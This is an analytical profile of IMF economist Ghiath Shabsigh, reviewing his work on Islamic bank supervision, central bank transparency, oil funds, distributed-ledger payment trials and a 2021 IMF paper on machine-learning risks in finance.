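# Ghiath Shabsigh: career at the International Monetary Fund and work on artificial intelligence in finance

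## Education and posts at the IMF

Ghiath Shabsigh is an economist who worked for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and has led the Islamic Financial Services Board (IFSB) since 1 April 2024. The IFSB, in Kuala Lumpur, writes international standards for Islamic finance. He has worked largely on Islamic banking and central banks, but he also co-wrote two IMF publications on artificial intelligence. The first is a 2021 departmental paper on machine learning in finance, and the second is a 2023 Fintech Note on the risks of generative AI, which produces new text or images. ("Fintech" means technology that changes how firms produce or deliver financial services.)

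### The department and the standing of its papers

The IMF is a Washington-based organisation of 191 member countries that promotes monetary cooperation and financial stability. Shabsigh worked in its Monetary and Capital Markets Department (MCM), which has about 400 staff. They look for threats to financial stability and advise governments and central banks on monetary policy, financial regulation, failing banks and digital money.

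An assistant director at the IMF is a senior manager. The IMF's list of *Senior Officials of the International Monetary Fund* begins with the managing director and four deputies, then the directors of departments. Assistant directors come lower. The IMF's biography of Mahvash Qureshi, an economist in the same department, shows the usual order of promotion. She was a deputy division chief, then assistant director and division chief, then deputy director, so an assistant director is at least two steps below the head of the department.

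Officials of that rank do not set IMF policy by publishing a paper. The IMF's blog carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and need not match those of the institution or its Executive Board, where representatives of the member countries make decisions. Working papers, departmental papers and Fintech Notes have the same standing. Policy papers, by contrast, are written by staff for the Executive Board, and the Board's decision becomes the IMF's position. The 2017 paper on Islamic banking by Shabsigh's team went to the Board, whereas the two AI publications give their authors' views.

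### A career with few dates

The IMF's biography of Shabsigh lists a PhD in monetary economics and international finance from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The IFSB's announcement of his appointment (2024) adds a master's degree in economic development, a bachelor's degree in economics and business, and professional qualifications in banking and securities operations. Neither organisation gives dates for these qualifications or the subject of his dissertation.

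In 1996 he published an article in the field of his doctorate. *The demand for money in Japan* (Bahmani-Oskooee and Shabsigh, 1996) uses cointegration analysis, a statistical method for testing whether quantities that each drift over time keep a steady relation in the long run. If the amount of money people want to hold follows income and interest rates in a stable way, a central bank has a better chance of predicting what a change in the money supply will do.

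By 1998 he was writing about Islamic finance for the IMF. A central bank normally influences credit by trading interest-bearing government securities and lending to banks at interest, and it can do neither where the law forbids interest. *Monetary Operations and Government Debt Management Under Islamic Banking* (Sundararajan, Marston and Shabsigh, 1998) described substitutes, including instruments then under development in Iran and Sudan. It also discussed how banks in such a system could borrow from one another and from the central bank. The date is consistent with the IFSB's statement in 2024 that he had 25 years of experience in the area.

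The IMF biography lists two posts but gives no dates. Shabsigh was chief of the division that managed the IMF's financial sector work in the Middle East and Central Asia, and later an assistant director in MCM. The biography also calls him the IMF's "lead expert on Islamic banking and finance", which seems to describe his expertise more than a rank. The Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, reported in *The IFIs and Islamic finance* (2008) that much of the IMF's work on Islamic finance sat in MCM's Middle East and Central Asia division, and counted at least eight technical assistance projects under way. This is presumably the division Shabsigh ran, but it is unclear whether he was running it in 2008.

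The biography is out of date, although the IMF still shows it on a page with a 2026 copyright line. In Jeddah in December 2023, the IFSB's governing council endorsed his appointment as Secretary-General, and he became the fourth person to hold the post in April 2024. He still held it on 3 February 2026, when the IFSB (2026) quoted him as Secretary-General at the opening of its summit in Muscat.

### Islamic banking and its supervision

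*Ensuring Financial Stability in Countries with Islamic Banking*, a 2017 policy paper, lists Shabsigh as leader of the staff team, with thirteen colleagues from four departments. This credit is the clearest evidence of what he did at the IMF, though it does not establish that he wrote any particular passage.

Islamic law, as the team summarised it, bans interest, gambling, excessive uncertainty in contracts and short sales (selling what one does not own). Investors may earn a return only by taking on risk, so a bank cannot earn one from a loan with guaranteed repayment. If a firm needs a machine that costs $10,000, the bank can instead buy it and resell it to the firm for $10,800, payable over a year. The markup serves much the same purpose as interest, but the bank bears the risks of ownership until it resells the machine. This contract is called a *murabahah*. Banks also buy assets and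 lease them out. Under profit-and-loss sharing, a bank instead puts money into a venture, takes an agreed share of any profit, and bears losses if the venture fails.

Islamic banks provide finance mostly through sales and leases. By the team's figures, these made up about 70 percent of the banks' assets and profit-and-loss sharing only about 5 percent, though in Indonesia one type of partnership contract alone accounted for 63 percent. Profit sharing is much more common in the banks' funding. At the end of 2015, about 40 percent of their liabilities were profit-sharing investment accounts, whose holders receive a share of what the bank earns and have no guarantee of getting their capital back.

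Those accounts change a supervisor's work. A conventional bank owes its depositors a fixed sum even if its loans go bad, so shareholders' capital absorbs losses first, and supervisors make sure there is enough of it. In an Islamic bank, the account holders can absorb some of the loss. Shabsigh's team thought this might make Islamic banks more resilient than conventional ones, provided they managed their risks well.

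But it is not obvious what an investment account is. Its holder resembles an investor in a fund, usually with weaker rights and less information. The team found that countries differed on whether deposit insurance should cover the account and where the holder should rank among claimants if the bank fails. To compete for customers, many banks also held back part of the profit in good years and paid it out in bad ones, which makes an investment account look more like an ordinary deposit. The team saw the resulting reserve as a useful buffer, but pointed out that the account holders, not the shareholders, paid for it.

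Supervisors of Islamic banks also have to consider religious compliance, which is not a concern at conventional banks. If customers stop believing that a bank follows Islamic law, they may withdraw their money, and if the bank is large enough, this could endanger other banks. Islamic banks also have difficulty raising cash quickly. Conventional banks hold government bonds that they can sell quickly or pledge to the central bank. The Islamic counterpart is the *sukuk*, a certificate that gives its holder a share in the ownership of an asset, but governments had issued too few of them.

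Banks had found a way round the shortage in commodity *murabahah*, a practice that made the team uneasy. The bank buys a commodity contract on an exchange and sells it to a customer at a markup, with payment due later. The customer, using the bank as agent, immediately resells the contract for cash. Neither wants the commodity itself, and the customer ends up with money now and a larger debt later, as with a loan. In reverse, the same trades give the bank something very like a fixed-return deposit. According to the team, most scholars of Islamic finance allowed the practice out of necessity. Of the 31 countries that answered an IMF survey in 2016, 35 percent had a market in which Islamic banks used it to fund one another.

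The team listed dangers including falls in commodity prices, the failure of a broker and much higher borrowing. The larger problem, arguably, is that such products weaken the argument that the banks are resilient, because that argument depends on account holders sharing losses. A bank that funds itself at fixed returns has given up that protection, but its supervisor may still be using rules that assume it exists.

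The Executive Board discussed the paper on 3 February 2017. It was the Board's first formal discussion of Islamic banking, although staff had given countries technical advice on the subject for some twenty years (IMF, 2017). In *Islamic Banking Proposals Get IMF Approval*, Shabsigh, Leckow and Zeidane (2017) explained why the industry deserved attention despite holding less than 2 percent of the world's banking assets. Its assets had grown from about $100 billion in the late 1990s to more than $1.5 trillion in 2016, and Islamic banks held over 15 percent of banking assets in 14 countries, including Malaysia, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The three believed that the IFSB had produced good standards over more than a decade of work, and that the next task was to get countries to apply them consistently.

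The IMF soon gave countries a reason to do so. Under *The Core Principles for Islamic Finance Regulations* (2018), its assessors would judge fully Islamic banking systems by the IFSB's principles. Where Islamic banks were important but operated beside conventional ones, assessors would use those principles to supplement the Basel Core Principles, the general international standard for bank supervision. Six years later, Shabsigh moved to Kuala Lumpur and took charge of the IFSB.

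Some of the 2017 problems have come up again there. In May 2026 the IFSB (2026) devoted its annual stability report to "hybrid risks", which arise when Islamic banks imitate conventional products, and warned that existing rules do not always capture them. Deposit insurance is also still under discussion. At the Muscat summit, Hüpkes (2026), who heads the International Association of Deposit Insurers, spoke at Shabsigh's invitation about applying the association's 2025 principles to Islamic finance.

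### Central bank transparency

Shabsigh's other IMF blog post, *Transparency Makes Central Banks More Effective and Trusted* (Adrian, Shabsigh and Khan, 2020), presented a new code of practice for central banks in July 2020. Tobias Adrian was then the director of MCM, Shabsigh's department.

The three authors start from the growth in central banks' powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, many central banks bought huge amounts of assets, and more of them took on the supervision of banks. They intervened again during the pandemic. Unelected officials were making larger decisions, and critics in many countries were questioning their independence. The three authors answered that a central bank keeps its independence by explaining its actions. If people can see what it does and why, they can check its actions against its legal mandate and have more reason not to interfere. Transparency and accountability,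 they wrote, become "the collateral guarantee of independence".

The code turns this into a checklist covering five areas: governance, policies, operations, outcomes and official relations (IMF 2020). In each, it grades good practice as "core", "expanded" or "comprehensive". A central bank can have itself assessed against the whole code or only the parts that suit its circumstances. The code is voluntary, and its designers, who consulted 73 central banks, did not intend it for ranking central banks or prescribing their mandates. It updated a 1999 code. *The Central Bank Transparency Code* (2020) records that the Executive Board had asked staff to cover the wider range of central bank activities since 2008 and to drop what other international standards already covered.

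Shabsigh and his co-authors asked for a clear policy explaining what the central bank keeps confidential and why. They accepted secrecy for interventions in currency markets, the management of reserves, supervisory decisions about individual banks, and emergency lending. News that a bank needs an emergency loan can start the run that the loan was meant to prevent.

This is sensible, but the post is an announcement and offers little evidence. According to its title, transparency makes central banks more effective, but the authors give no measurements to support that. A voluntary code also puts the least pressure on the central banks that most want to avoid scrutiny. The IMF has continued to argue for transparency. Adrian, Alwazir and colleagues (2023) did so in *Central Banks Must Enhance Transparency to Build Trust*, when rising interest rates had brought new calls to limit central banks'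 autonomy. Shabsigh was not an author of that piece. His name on the 2020 post links him to the presentation of the code but does not prove that he drafted it.

### The fintech label

The IMF's biography of Shabsigh lists no fintech post, although his AI publications could easily give the impression that he held one. In its 2024 announcement, the IFSB, his next employer, credited him with a "pivotal role" in driving the IMF's "central banking and fintech initiatives". This is good evidence that he worked on fintech, though an organisation introducing its new head has reason to be generous. The only IMF title for him in the announcement is assistant director.

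Digital money and financial regulation both fall within MCM's work, so he could write about fintech without a fintech title. His record in fintech consists of a 2020 note on distributed ledgers (records that several parties keep in synchronised copies) and the two later publications on AI.

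## Research before AI: oil funds and distributed ledgers

Before he wrote about AI, Shabsigh published on oil funds and distributed ledgers, which call for very different evidence. In 2007 he and Nadeem Ilahi used thirty years of national statistics to examine whether oil funds stabilize an economy. In 2020 he and two co-authors reviewed trials of distributed ledgers in payment systems. Banks were using almost none of the technology for real payments, so there was little data to analyze.

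### Do oil funds steady an economy?

An oil fund is a state fund that saves part of a country's oil revenue. Some governments use one to save for future generations, and others to smooth the budget, paying in when the oil price is high and withdrawing money when it is low. The average oil price more than tripled between 1999 and 2006 (Ossowski, Villafuerte and colleagues, 2007, *Oil Boom Tests Producing Countries*), and the funds became fashionable. Much of the early research concluded that they were redundant, since a government could do the same job with well-designed budget policies.

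Shabsigh and Ilahi (2007), in *Looking Beyond the Fiscal*, thought this research too narrow because it judged the funds mainly by their effect on the budget. Oil money also affects the rest of the economy. Suppose a rise in the oil price brings a government an extra $1 billion. To spend it at home, the government sells the dollars to the central bank for local currency, which ends up in people's bank accounts. The money supply grows, and prices tend to rise with it. When the oil price falls, the reverse happens. A fund that keeps the dollars abroad should reduce both effects.

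To test this, the two economists assembled a panel, a set of data that follows the same countries over many years. Theirs covered 15 oil exporters, with and without funds, from 1973 to 2003. They measured the volatility of broad money (cash plus most bank deposits), of consumer prices and of the real exchange rate, which compares the cost of a country's goods with the cost of goods abroad. In its simplest form, a regression for this question is:

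volatility = a + b × fund + c × other conditions + error

Here "fund" is 1 in years when a country has an oil fund and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the difference in volatility associated with having a fund, after controlling for the other conditions. If b is negative, countries with funds have lower volatility.

*An Econometric Study on the Classification and Effectiveness of Natural Resource Funds* (Taguchi and Ganbayar, 2022) lists three estimation methods for the 2007 paper. Ordinary least squares pools every country and year. A fixed-effects model compares each country with its own average, so permanent differences between countries drop out. A random-effects model also allows for permanent differences, but it assumes they are unrelated to whether a country has a fund, which a sceptic would doubt.

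Shabsigh and Ilahi found that oil funds were associated with lower inflation and less volatility in money and prices. For the real exchange rate, the association was negative but statistically weak, so it could easily be due to chance. This matters because one of the main reasons for having a fund is to stop an oil boom from pushing up the real exchange rate and making the country's other exports too expensive to compete.

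Even the stronger results do not show that the funds caused the stability. A country with a careful finance ministry may be more likely to create a fund, and it might have had stable prices anyway. Elbadawi, Soto and Youssef (2018), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Macroeconomic Stabilization in the Home Economy*, ask whether prudent countries set up funds or funds make countries prudent. There is some evidence that prudence comes first. Taguchi and Ganbayar report that a 2001 IMF study found that countries with more prudent spending policies tended to be the ones that established funds.

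Fixed effects solve only part of the problem, because they control for permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Kuwait but not for changes that coincide with the fund's creation. If a new government creates an oil fund and appoints a tougher central bank governor in the same year, the fund's estimated effect may include the effect of the governor's policies.

Timing matters too. In Taguchi and Ganbayar's list of stabilisation funds, those of Venezuela, Iran, Azerbaijan, Algeria and Kazakhstan all date from 1998 to 2000, so data that end in 2003 can cover only a few years of their operation. Inflation was also lower across much of the world in those years. Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez (2023) point out in *Do Sovereign Wealth Funds Reduce Fiscal Policy Pro-cyclicality?* that governments sometimes create funds after a bad period. Calmer years are likely to follow unusually turbulent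 ones, whatever the government does.

### The dispute over the funds

Some of the strongest sceptics were Shabsigh's own colleagues at the IMF. In *Oil Funds*, Davis, Ossowski and two colleagues from its Fiscal Affairs Department asked whether the funds were a solution or "just a problem posing as one". The same four economists wrote the 2001 study, which examined 12 countries from 1965 to 1999 and found no significant effect on government spending, according to Koh (2017) in *Fiscal Policy in Oil-exporting Countries*. Villafuerte, Ossowski and colleagues studied more countries in *Managing the Oil Revenue Boom* (2008). By Koh's account, they did not find that oil funds explained fiscal outcomes, though better institutions were associated with a looser link between revenue and spending. Koh also cites work by Crain and Devlin in which resource funds were associated with more volatile spending,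 particularly in oil exporters.

The sceptics studied government spending and budgets, while Shabsigh and Ilahi's 2007 paper covered money, prices and the exchange rate, so the results do not directly contradict each other. They are still hard to reconcile, because a fund that leaves spending unchanged would not obviously steady the money supply. It could do so if the government saved its oil dollars abroad and paid for the same spending by selling bonds to savers at home, since the bond sales would take back the money that the spending put in. The simpler explanation is that countries with funds also tended to have better monetary policy, in which case the funds deserve little of the credit.

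Later studies are more favourable to the funds, including on fiscal outcomes, which the sceptics had examined. Koh studied 42 oil exporters from 1960 to 2014 and found that, in countries with weak institutions, funds were associated with steadier government consumption and a steadier real exchange rate, the outcome for which the 2007 evidence was weakest. Elbadawi and colleagues used data on around 120 countries and a method meant to separate the effect of a fund from the reasons for creating it. They found that funds helped to stabilise budgets.

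Al-Sadiq and Gutiérrez addressed causation most directly, using data on 182 countries from 1980 to 2019. They matched countries that had a stabilisation fund with countries that had seemed about equally likely to create one but had not. Government consumption was roughly 14 percent less volatile in the countries with funds. Their other method, which models the decision to create a fund together with volatility, gave a coefficient of −0.62 on the logarithm of volatility, or a reduction of about 46 percent. The two methods correct for the same bias but give very different estimates, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Matching also accounts only for measurable differences between countries, and the quality of a finance ministry is hard to measure.

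Shabsigh and Ilahi were probably right that the earlier research was too narrow. But their paper shows only a correlation in 15 countries, which does not prove that an oil fund will stabilize an economy.

### How a payment settles, with and without a distributed ledger

Thirteen years later, Shabsigh, Khiaonarong and Leinonen (2020) reviewed 23 trials and research projects, counting each phase separately, in *Distributed Ledger Technology Experiments in Payments and Settlements*. They focused on large transfers between banks, securities trades and cross-border payments, and left out retail payments.

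Suppose a company that banks with Bank A owes $5 million to a supplier that banks with Bank B. Both banks have accounts at the central bank. In most countries the payment goes through a real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system, which settles payments one at a time and in full:

1. Bank A sends the central bank an instruction to pay.
2. The central bank's system checks whether Bank A has $5 million in its account.
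3. If it does, the system takes the money from Bank A's account and adds it to Bank B's. The payment is now final, and Bank B can credit the supplier.
4. If it does not, the payment may wait in a queue while the system looks for payments coming the other way that it can set against it.

The central bank keeps the ledger that counts. The two banks keep records of their own and have to reconcile them with it.

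To pay Bank B $5 million on a distributed ledger, Bank A first exchanges some of its money at the central bank for digital tokens, which Shabsigh and colleagues describe as basically deposit receipts. Bank A then signs a transfer of the tokens with a cryptographic key. One or more computers known as validators check the transfer, mainly to make sure that Bank A has not already spent the same tokens. Once they approve it, the participants' copies of the ledger update together, and Bank B can spend the tokens or exchange them for ordinary central bank money.

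The central bank still backs the tokens in this arrangement and may also run the validators. None of the prototypes used Bitcoin's design, in which anonymous computers compete to add transactions to a public record, because it was too slow for large payments and offered too little privacy. The central banks' tests pointed to closed networks with approved members. On Corda, a ledger developed by a consortium of financial institutions, only the two banks and a "notary" validate a payment. This is quick, but it brings back a good deal of centralisation, because the notary sees every transaction and a security failure there could endanger the whole network.

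### What the trials found

Four central bank projects began with domestic payments and then moved on to securities and foreign currencies:

| Project | Domestic payments between banks | Securities | Cross-border payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper (Canada) | Phases 1 and 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4, with Singapore |
| Ubin (Singapore) | Phases 1 and 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4, with Canada |
| Stella (euro area and Japan) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
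| Inthanon (Thailand) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3, with Hong Kong |

South Africa's Project Khokha and Brazil's Project Salt dealt only with domestic payments. The review also covered private ventures such as JPM Coin, J.P. Morgan's token for payments between its institutional clients.

All the project teams concluded that the technology was feasible, at least to some extent. A distributed ledger can update both banks' accounts within seconds, but domestic RTGS systems already settled in real time, which limited the gain in speed. Shabsigh and colleagues wrote that a conventional system could also offer several of the advertised benefits, including strong encryption and parallel copies of the records.

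The case for distributed ledgers was stronger in cross-border payments, where there is no common settlement system and banks must hold accounts with one another. Canada and Singapore linked two different ledgers so that a payment in one currency went through only if the payment in the other did too, without a trusted intermediary. The domestic securities trials similarly made delivery of a security conditional on payment for it.

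Immediate settlement can require banks to have more liquidity, or money ready for payments. If Bank A owes Bank B $100 million and Bank B owes Bank A $90 million, Bank A needs only $10 million if the system nets the two debts, but $100 million if it has to pay first and in full. The prototypes depended on money that the banks had put in beforehand. Queues and netting would reduce the amount needed, but Shabsigh and colleagues thought these features could require a separate central layer, which would undermine the purpose of a distributed system. They proposed testing a system that splits a payment into parts and settles each part as tokens become available.

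There was little evidence on resilience. The European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan reported that ledger-based systems were more reliable than traditional ones, but they did not compare the costs. Keeping several copies of a ledger gives some protection if one computer fails, but less against a mistaken or fraudulent payment, which can reach every copy within seconds. Shabsigh and colleagues also warned that real-time systems could speed up a bank run.

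The paper overstates the certainty of settlement finality, the point after which nobody can reverse a payment. The prototypes met the requirement, and the main text states that old transactions cannot be changed. But according to a footnote, a majority of the validators on a closed ledger, or a single validator with special rights, could go back to an earlier block and reverse a payment. Finality therefore depends on who controls the validators and what the rules forbid them to do, as well as on the software.

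### From trial to live use

The trials could show only that the software worked under conditions their designers chose. Nearly all the payment prototypes were separate from the systems banks used, and only one, in Singapore, had a direct link to the existing RTGS system. Designers of the securities projects assumed that exchanges, brokers and custodians would carry on much as before, although removing some of those layers was supposed to be one of the technology's benefits. Almost none of the projects included a comparison of costs and benefits. The review also relied on public information, much of it from the institutions that had run the trials and had some reason to present them as successes. Shabsigh and colleagues were cautious about the results and doubted that distributed ledgers would be widely used for large-value payments.

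The outcome of the most ambitious project they covered supported the caution. ASX, the Australian stock exchange, had planned to put its securities settlement on a distributed ledger in 2021, but it halted the work in November 2022 and later chose conventional software. Central banks are still pursuing the technology. In July 2025 the European Central Bank approved a plan to connect distributed ledgers to its existing settlement system, a more modest aim than replacing it.

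The IMF published the note on 24 June 2020, so Shabsigh was writing about financial technology before his first paper on AI. His share of the technical analysis is less clear. The note draws on a 1999 study of liquidity and speed in payment systems co-written by Leinonen, whom the IMF had hired as a consultant. The three authors mention AI only in passing, most notably when they suggest that AI systems monitoring payments in real time could detect a bank run early enough to stop it. They cite no trial of the idea.

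## The 2021 paper on machine learning in finance

Machine learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a person wrote. A bank can train such a program on the records of past borrowers and use it to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. Boukherouaa, Shabsigh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the uses of these programs in finance and classified their risks in *Powering the Digital Economy*, which the IMF published on 22 October 2021.

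### An economist and a data specialist

Shabsigh's department issued the paper with the IMF's Information Technology Department. El Bachir Boukherouaa and Shabsigh prepared it with six collaborators. Boukherouaa was chief of the Data and Economics Division in the IT department in December 2023, with expertise in big data and machine learning, according to The AI Summit New York's conference profile *EL Bachir Boukherouaa*. Boukherouaa may have held a different post in 2021.

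The pairing suggests how a specialist in Islamic banking came to write about AI, though no document explains it. Shabsigh's department could add its knowledge of banks and their supervisors to the IT department's knowledge of the models. His note on distributed ledgers, published sixteen months earlier, would have made him a natural choice for the financial half of the work. This is an inference, and so is any division of the text between him and his co-author. At least one reference in the bibliography seems to have passed through his inbox, because an email security filter rewrote its web link, which still contains his IMF address.

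The paper contains no new data. Boukherouaa and colleagues relied on published research, other organisations' surveys, examples from firms and central banks, and their own reasoning. Some of this material is weak. They cite a survey in which 77 percent of financial institutions expected AI to be highly important to their business within two years, but this figure measures only expectations. They also cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $1 trillion to banks, which comes from McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. The examples of what institutions had built are more useful.

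### What banks and supervisors used it for

Conventional lenders look at an applicant's credit history, which many people do not have. Machine learning models can instead draw on bill payments, online searches and social media activity. Boukherouaa and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which machine learning cut banks' losses on delinquent customers by up to 25 percent.

Banks also used machine learning against money laundering. Their systems flag suspicious transactions, but the vast majority of the alerts are false alarms that staff still have to check. A model that learns how customers normally behave can remove some of these false alarms, which leaves staff more time for the cases more likely to be real.

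Public authorities were experimenting too. The Bank of Thailand used AI to analyse the minutes of banks' board meetings, and the Bank of Italy tracked inflation expectations through millions of Twitter messages a day. But central banks had generally been slow to adopt the technology, which Boukherouaa and colleagues attributed to culture, politics, law and a shortage of skills.

### How a model goes wrong

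A lending model learns from past decisions and their results, so it can repeat their flaws. If few people from some group received loans, the model has little evidence about that group and its predictions for members are less certain, which favours applicants from better-represented groups. The records may also reflect past prejudice. Amazon found that its experimental recruiting tool marked down women because it had learned from years of hiring decisions that favoured men. The people who build a model also choose which facts about an applicant it may consider, so their assumptions can affect its predictions.

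Boukherouaa and colleagues call the result "embedded bias", meaning systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system. But they also point out that mood does not affect a model's decisions, and that investigators may be able to examine those decisions more thoroughly than a loan officer's.

That defence is slightly at odds with their next worry, that nobody may be able to explain what the model did. They describe a general trade-off between flexibility and explainability. A flexible model can capture complicated relationships and usually predicts better, but it is harder to see why it gave a particular answer.

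Take an invented scoring rule, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

score = 600 + 2 × income − 3 × debt

An applicant who earns $50,000 and owes $20,000 scores 600 + 100 − 60, or 640, and can easily work out that repaying $10,000 of the debt would add 30 points. But the rule assumes that each extra $1,000 of debt has the same effect on every applicant's risk, which is probably false. A flexible model can let the effect of debt depend on income, type of job and hundreds of other facts. Its predictions may improve, but the applicant can no longer look at a single number to see how much the debt mattered.

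Analysts can partly remedy this by changing one input at a time and watching the output, or by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one. Boukherouaa and colleagues warn that the imitation may not be faithful, and that a full explanation could help people game the model. They suggest that regulators ask for different levels of explanation depending on what is at stake. This seems right, since someone refused a mortgage should get a better explanation than someone shown a badly chosen advertisement. Testing also helps reconcile the two worries. An investigator can submit thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers, without understanding how the model works.

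Removing names from data is not enough to protect privacy, because a model can sometimes identify a person from a pattern of behaviour. It may also retain personal details from its training data and reveal them in its output. Outsiders who can only query a model may still be able to find out whether a particular person's record was in that data. According to Boukherouaa and colleagues, existing privacy laws, including the European Union's, were not written with such attacks in mind.

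Attackers can also tamper with the data. If they corrupt the examples a model is trained on, it can make errors that ordinary tests may not reveal. They can also make small changes to the data a model receives in use. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a panda, which an image recognition system confidently labelled a gibbon after alterations too slight for a person to notice. A bank whose models had been corrupted could misprice its risks without knowing it, though Boukherouaa and colleagues give no example of this happening to a financial firm.

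They do have a real example of the last kind of failure, in which conditions change and the patterns a model learned no longer hold. In the acute phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans lost jobs at a record rate and defaults rose, yet credit scores across the country improved. Temporary relief measures had broken the usual link between borrowers' credit records and their finances. If a man lost his job and his lender let him postpone his payments, his record would show no missed payment, so a model trained before the pandemic would treat him as a good risk, even if he could not pay once the relief ended.

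This is good evidence that a credit score can mislead in a crisis, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because the problem was in the data. The simple scoring rule above would have made the same mistake if it had relied on missed payments. A flexible model might do worse in such conditions, since it depends on subtler patterns that may stop holding sooner, but the pandemic case does not test that.

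### From one bank to the whole system

A bad model at one bank mainly harms that bank, but Boukherouaa and colleagues also looked for ways in which AI could endanger many institutions at once. The most straightforward is dependence on a few suppliers, which can arise because AI systems are specialised and larger suppliers tend to attract still more customers. If most banks rent models or computing power from the same companies, a failure at one of those companies can disrupt them all.

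Common suppliers can do harm even when their systems are running. Banks that use similar models and data will tend to make similar judgments, including similar mistakes. In an invented example, three lenders each have a 5 percent chance of misjudging some risk, such as a fall in house prices. If they use separate models whose errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent. If they share one model, the chance is 5 percent, 400 times as high.

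| Lenders that misjudge the risk | Three models with independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7375% | 95% |
| One | 13.5375% | 0% |
| Two | 0.7125% | 0% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 5% |

The average number of mistaken lenders is the same in both columns, and a shared model makes it more likely that no lender is wrong. So each bank, looking only at its own record, has no reason to object. The danger appears only in the system as a whole, where two sound lenders can no longer make up for a third that has stopped lending or failed. A more accurate shared model would not remove this danger. If its error rate fell from 5 to 2 percent, all three lenders would still be wrong together 160 times as often as with independent models that had a 5 percent error rate.

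Real banks fall between the columns. Models from different suppliers can learn from the same data and make the same error, and two banks can adapt one supplier's model in different ways. Boukherouaa and colleagues argued qualitatively and did not estimate how similar the models were.

The other main concern in the paper is procyclicality, the tendency of lending to amplify booms and slumps. When defaults fall, banks lend more freely. Easier credit helps struggling borrowers keep up with their payments, so defaults fall again, which encourages banks to lend still more. In a slump the process reverses. Procyclicality is much older than AI, but models that adjust automatically could speed it up, and if nobody can explain the models, supervisors may be slow to notice. In a severe shock, if many models reacted wrongly at once, they could spread the damage and make the government's response less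 effective.

The pandemic case does not fit this account very well. Credit scores rose during a slump, so lenders who trusted them would have lent more when procyclical lenders would have cut back. That might have helped the economy for a while but led to loans that later went bad. Models can evidently fail by encouraging too much lending in a slump as well as too little, so a supervisor who watches only for amplified swings could miss some failures.

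### Advice, and the gap between countries

Boukherouaa and colleagues wanted regulators to "broadly welcome" AI in finance and prepare for its risks. They said a bank that uses AI to grant credit should have a plan for detecting bias and should disclose where its data come from. They also wanted cybersecurity rules to extend to training data. Model developers should follow good software engineering practices, such as constant monitoring and having different people build and check a system. Supervisors needed to hire people who understood the technology and its risks.

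The advice is sensible but general. Some authorities, including those of Singapore and the Netherlands, had published principles for AI in finance, while others believed their existing rules were enough. Boukherouaa and colleagues reported both approaches without comparing the results. They also stated that AI in finance had "proven to be most effective" in countries with a national AI strategy. About 60 countries had one, but the paper does not support the claim by comparing them with the rest.

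Boukherouaa and colleagues were more pointed about poorer countries, noting that the benefits of AI had gone mostly to advanced economies and a few emerging markets. A cheap AI tool for judging borrowers would be especially valuable in a country with no credit registry, where lenders have little information, but such countries often lacked the investment, research and trained people to build one. Many widely spoken languages also had too little text online to train a good model, so translation and automated customer service worked badly in them. The paper recommended investment in infrastructure, skills, risk management and better conditions for business, and suggested that international organisations could help by raising money and sharing knowledge. The IMF is one of those organisations, which may be why a paper about banks covers the subject at such length.

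### The speeches of autumn 2021

One week after the paper's publication, Tobias Adrian, Shabsigh's director at the IMF, spoke at an online workshop on AI and finance. His speech, *AI and Regtech* (Adrian 2021), closely followed the paper's list of risks, including bias, opaque decisions and similar judgments across banks, and the published version links to the paper. Adrian also described a future financial system in which the AI programs of lenders and supervisors might communicate directly and even carry out remedies.

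On 10 November, Bo Li, a deputy managing director, drew on three recent IMF papers about data, AI and cyber risk. The AI paper was almost certainly the one by Boukherouaa and colleagues. In *Opening Remarks by Deputy Managing Director Bo Li*, Li (2021) listed the same benefits and dangers of AI as they did, and also acknowledged that nobody fully understood its strengths and weaknesses. Their paper was not IMF policy, but within three weeks two senior IMF officials were presenting much the same views to outside audiences.

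### What supervisors have measured since

The paper lists risks, but Boukherouaa and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of the failures was or what it would cost. They were open about this, writing that the effect on financial stability was "yet to be fully assessed" and that users, developers and regulators did not yet fully understand the technology. That was reasonable in 2021, but it limits the paper's use, because a supervisor with a small staff could not learn from it which risk to tackle first.

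The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, have since begun surveying British firms every two years about their use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75 percent of firms were using AI, up from 58 percent in 2022. The figure was 86 percent in the October 2026 survey, which had 196 responses, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned against direct comparison because the firms and the questions had changed.

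The 86 percent figure describes the firms that answered the regulators and cannot be applied to every small broker in the country. A British government survey in early 2025, cited in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, covered a broader group and found that only 21 percent of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI.

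Reliance on outside suppliers has grown, as the 2021 paper predicted. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that suppliers provided 17 percent of firms' AI systems in 2022, 33 percent in 2024 and 39 percent in 2026. Among the systems that firms considered most important, the supplier share rose from 35 to 53 percent in two years. Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77 percent for those they built. In 2021, concerns about explainability were mostly about the models' mathematics, but many banks now face the simpler obstacle of using models that belong to other companies.

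The suppliers are also few. According to DIGIT, the three largest accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. For 2024, CMS's *BoE/FCA* gives the top three 73 percent of cloud providers, 44 percent of model providers and 33 percent of data providers. Two banks that rent computers from the same company can suffer the same outage even if they run quite different models. Shared mistakes like those in the lenders' example come from common models and data, where concentration was much lower, at least in 2024. A supplier's market share also doesn't measure how often its customers' models are wrong at the same time, which is the figure needed to fill in that table for real banks.

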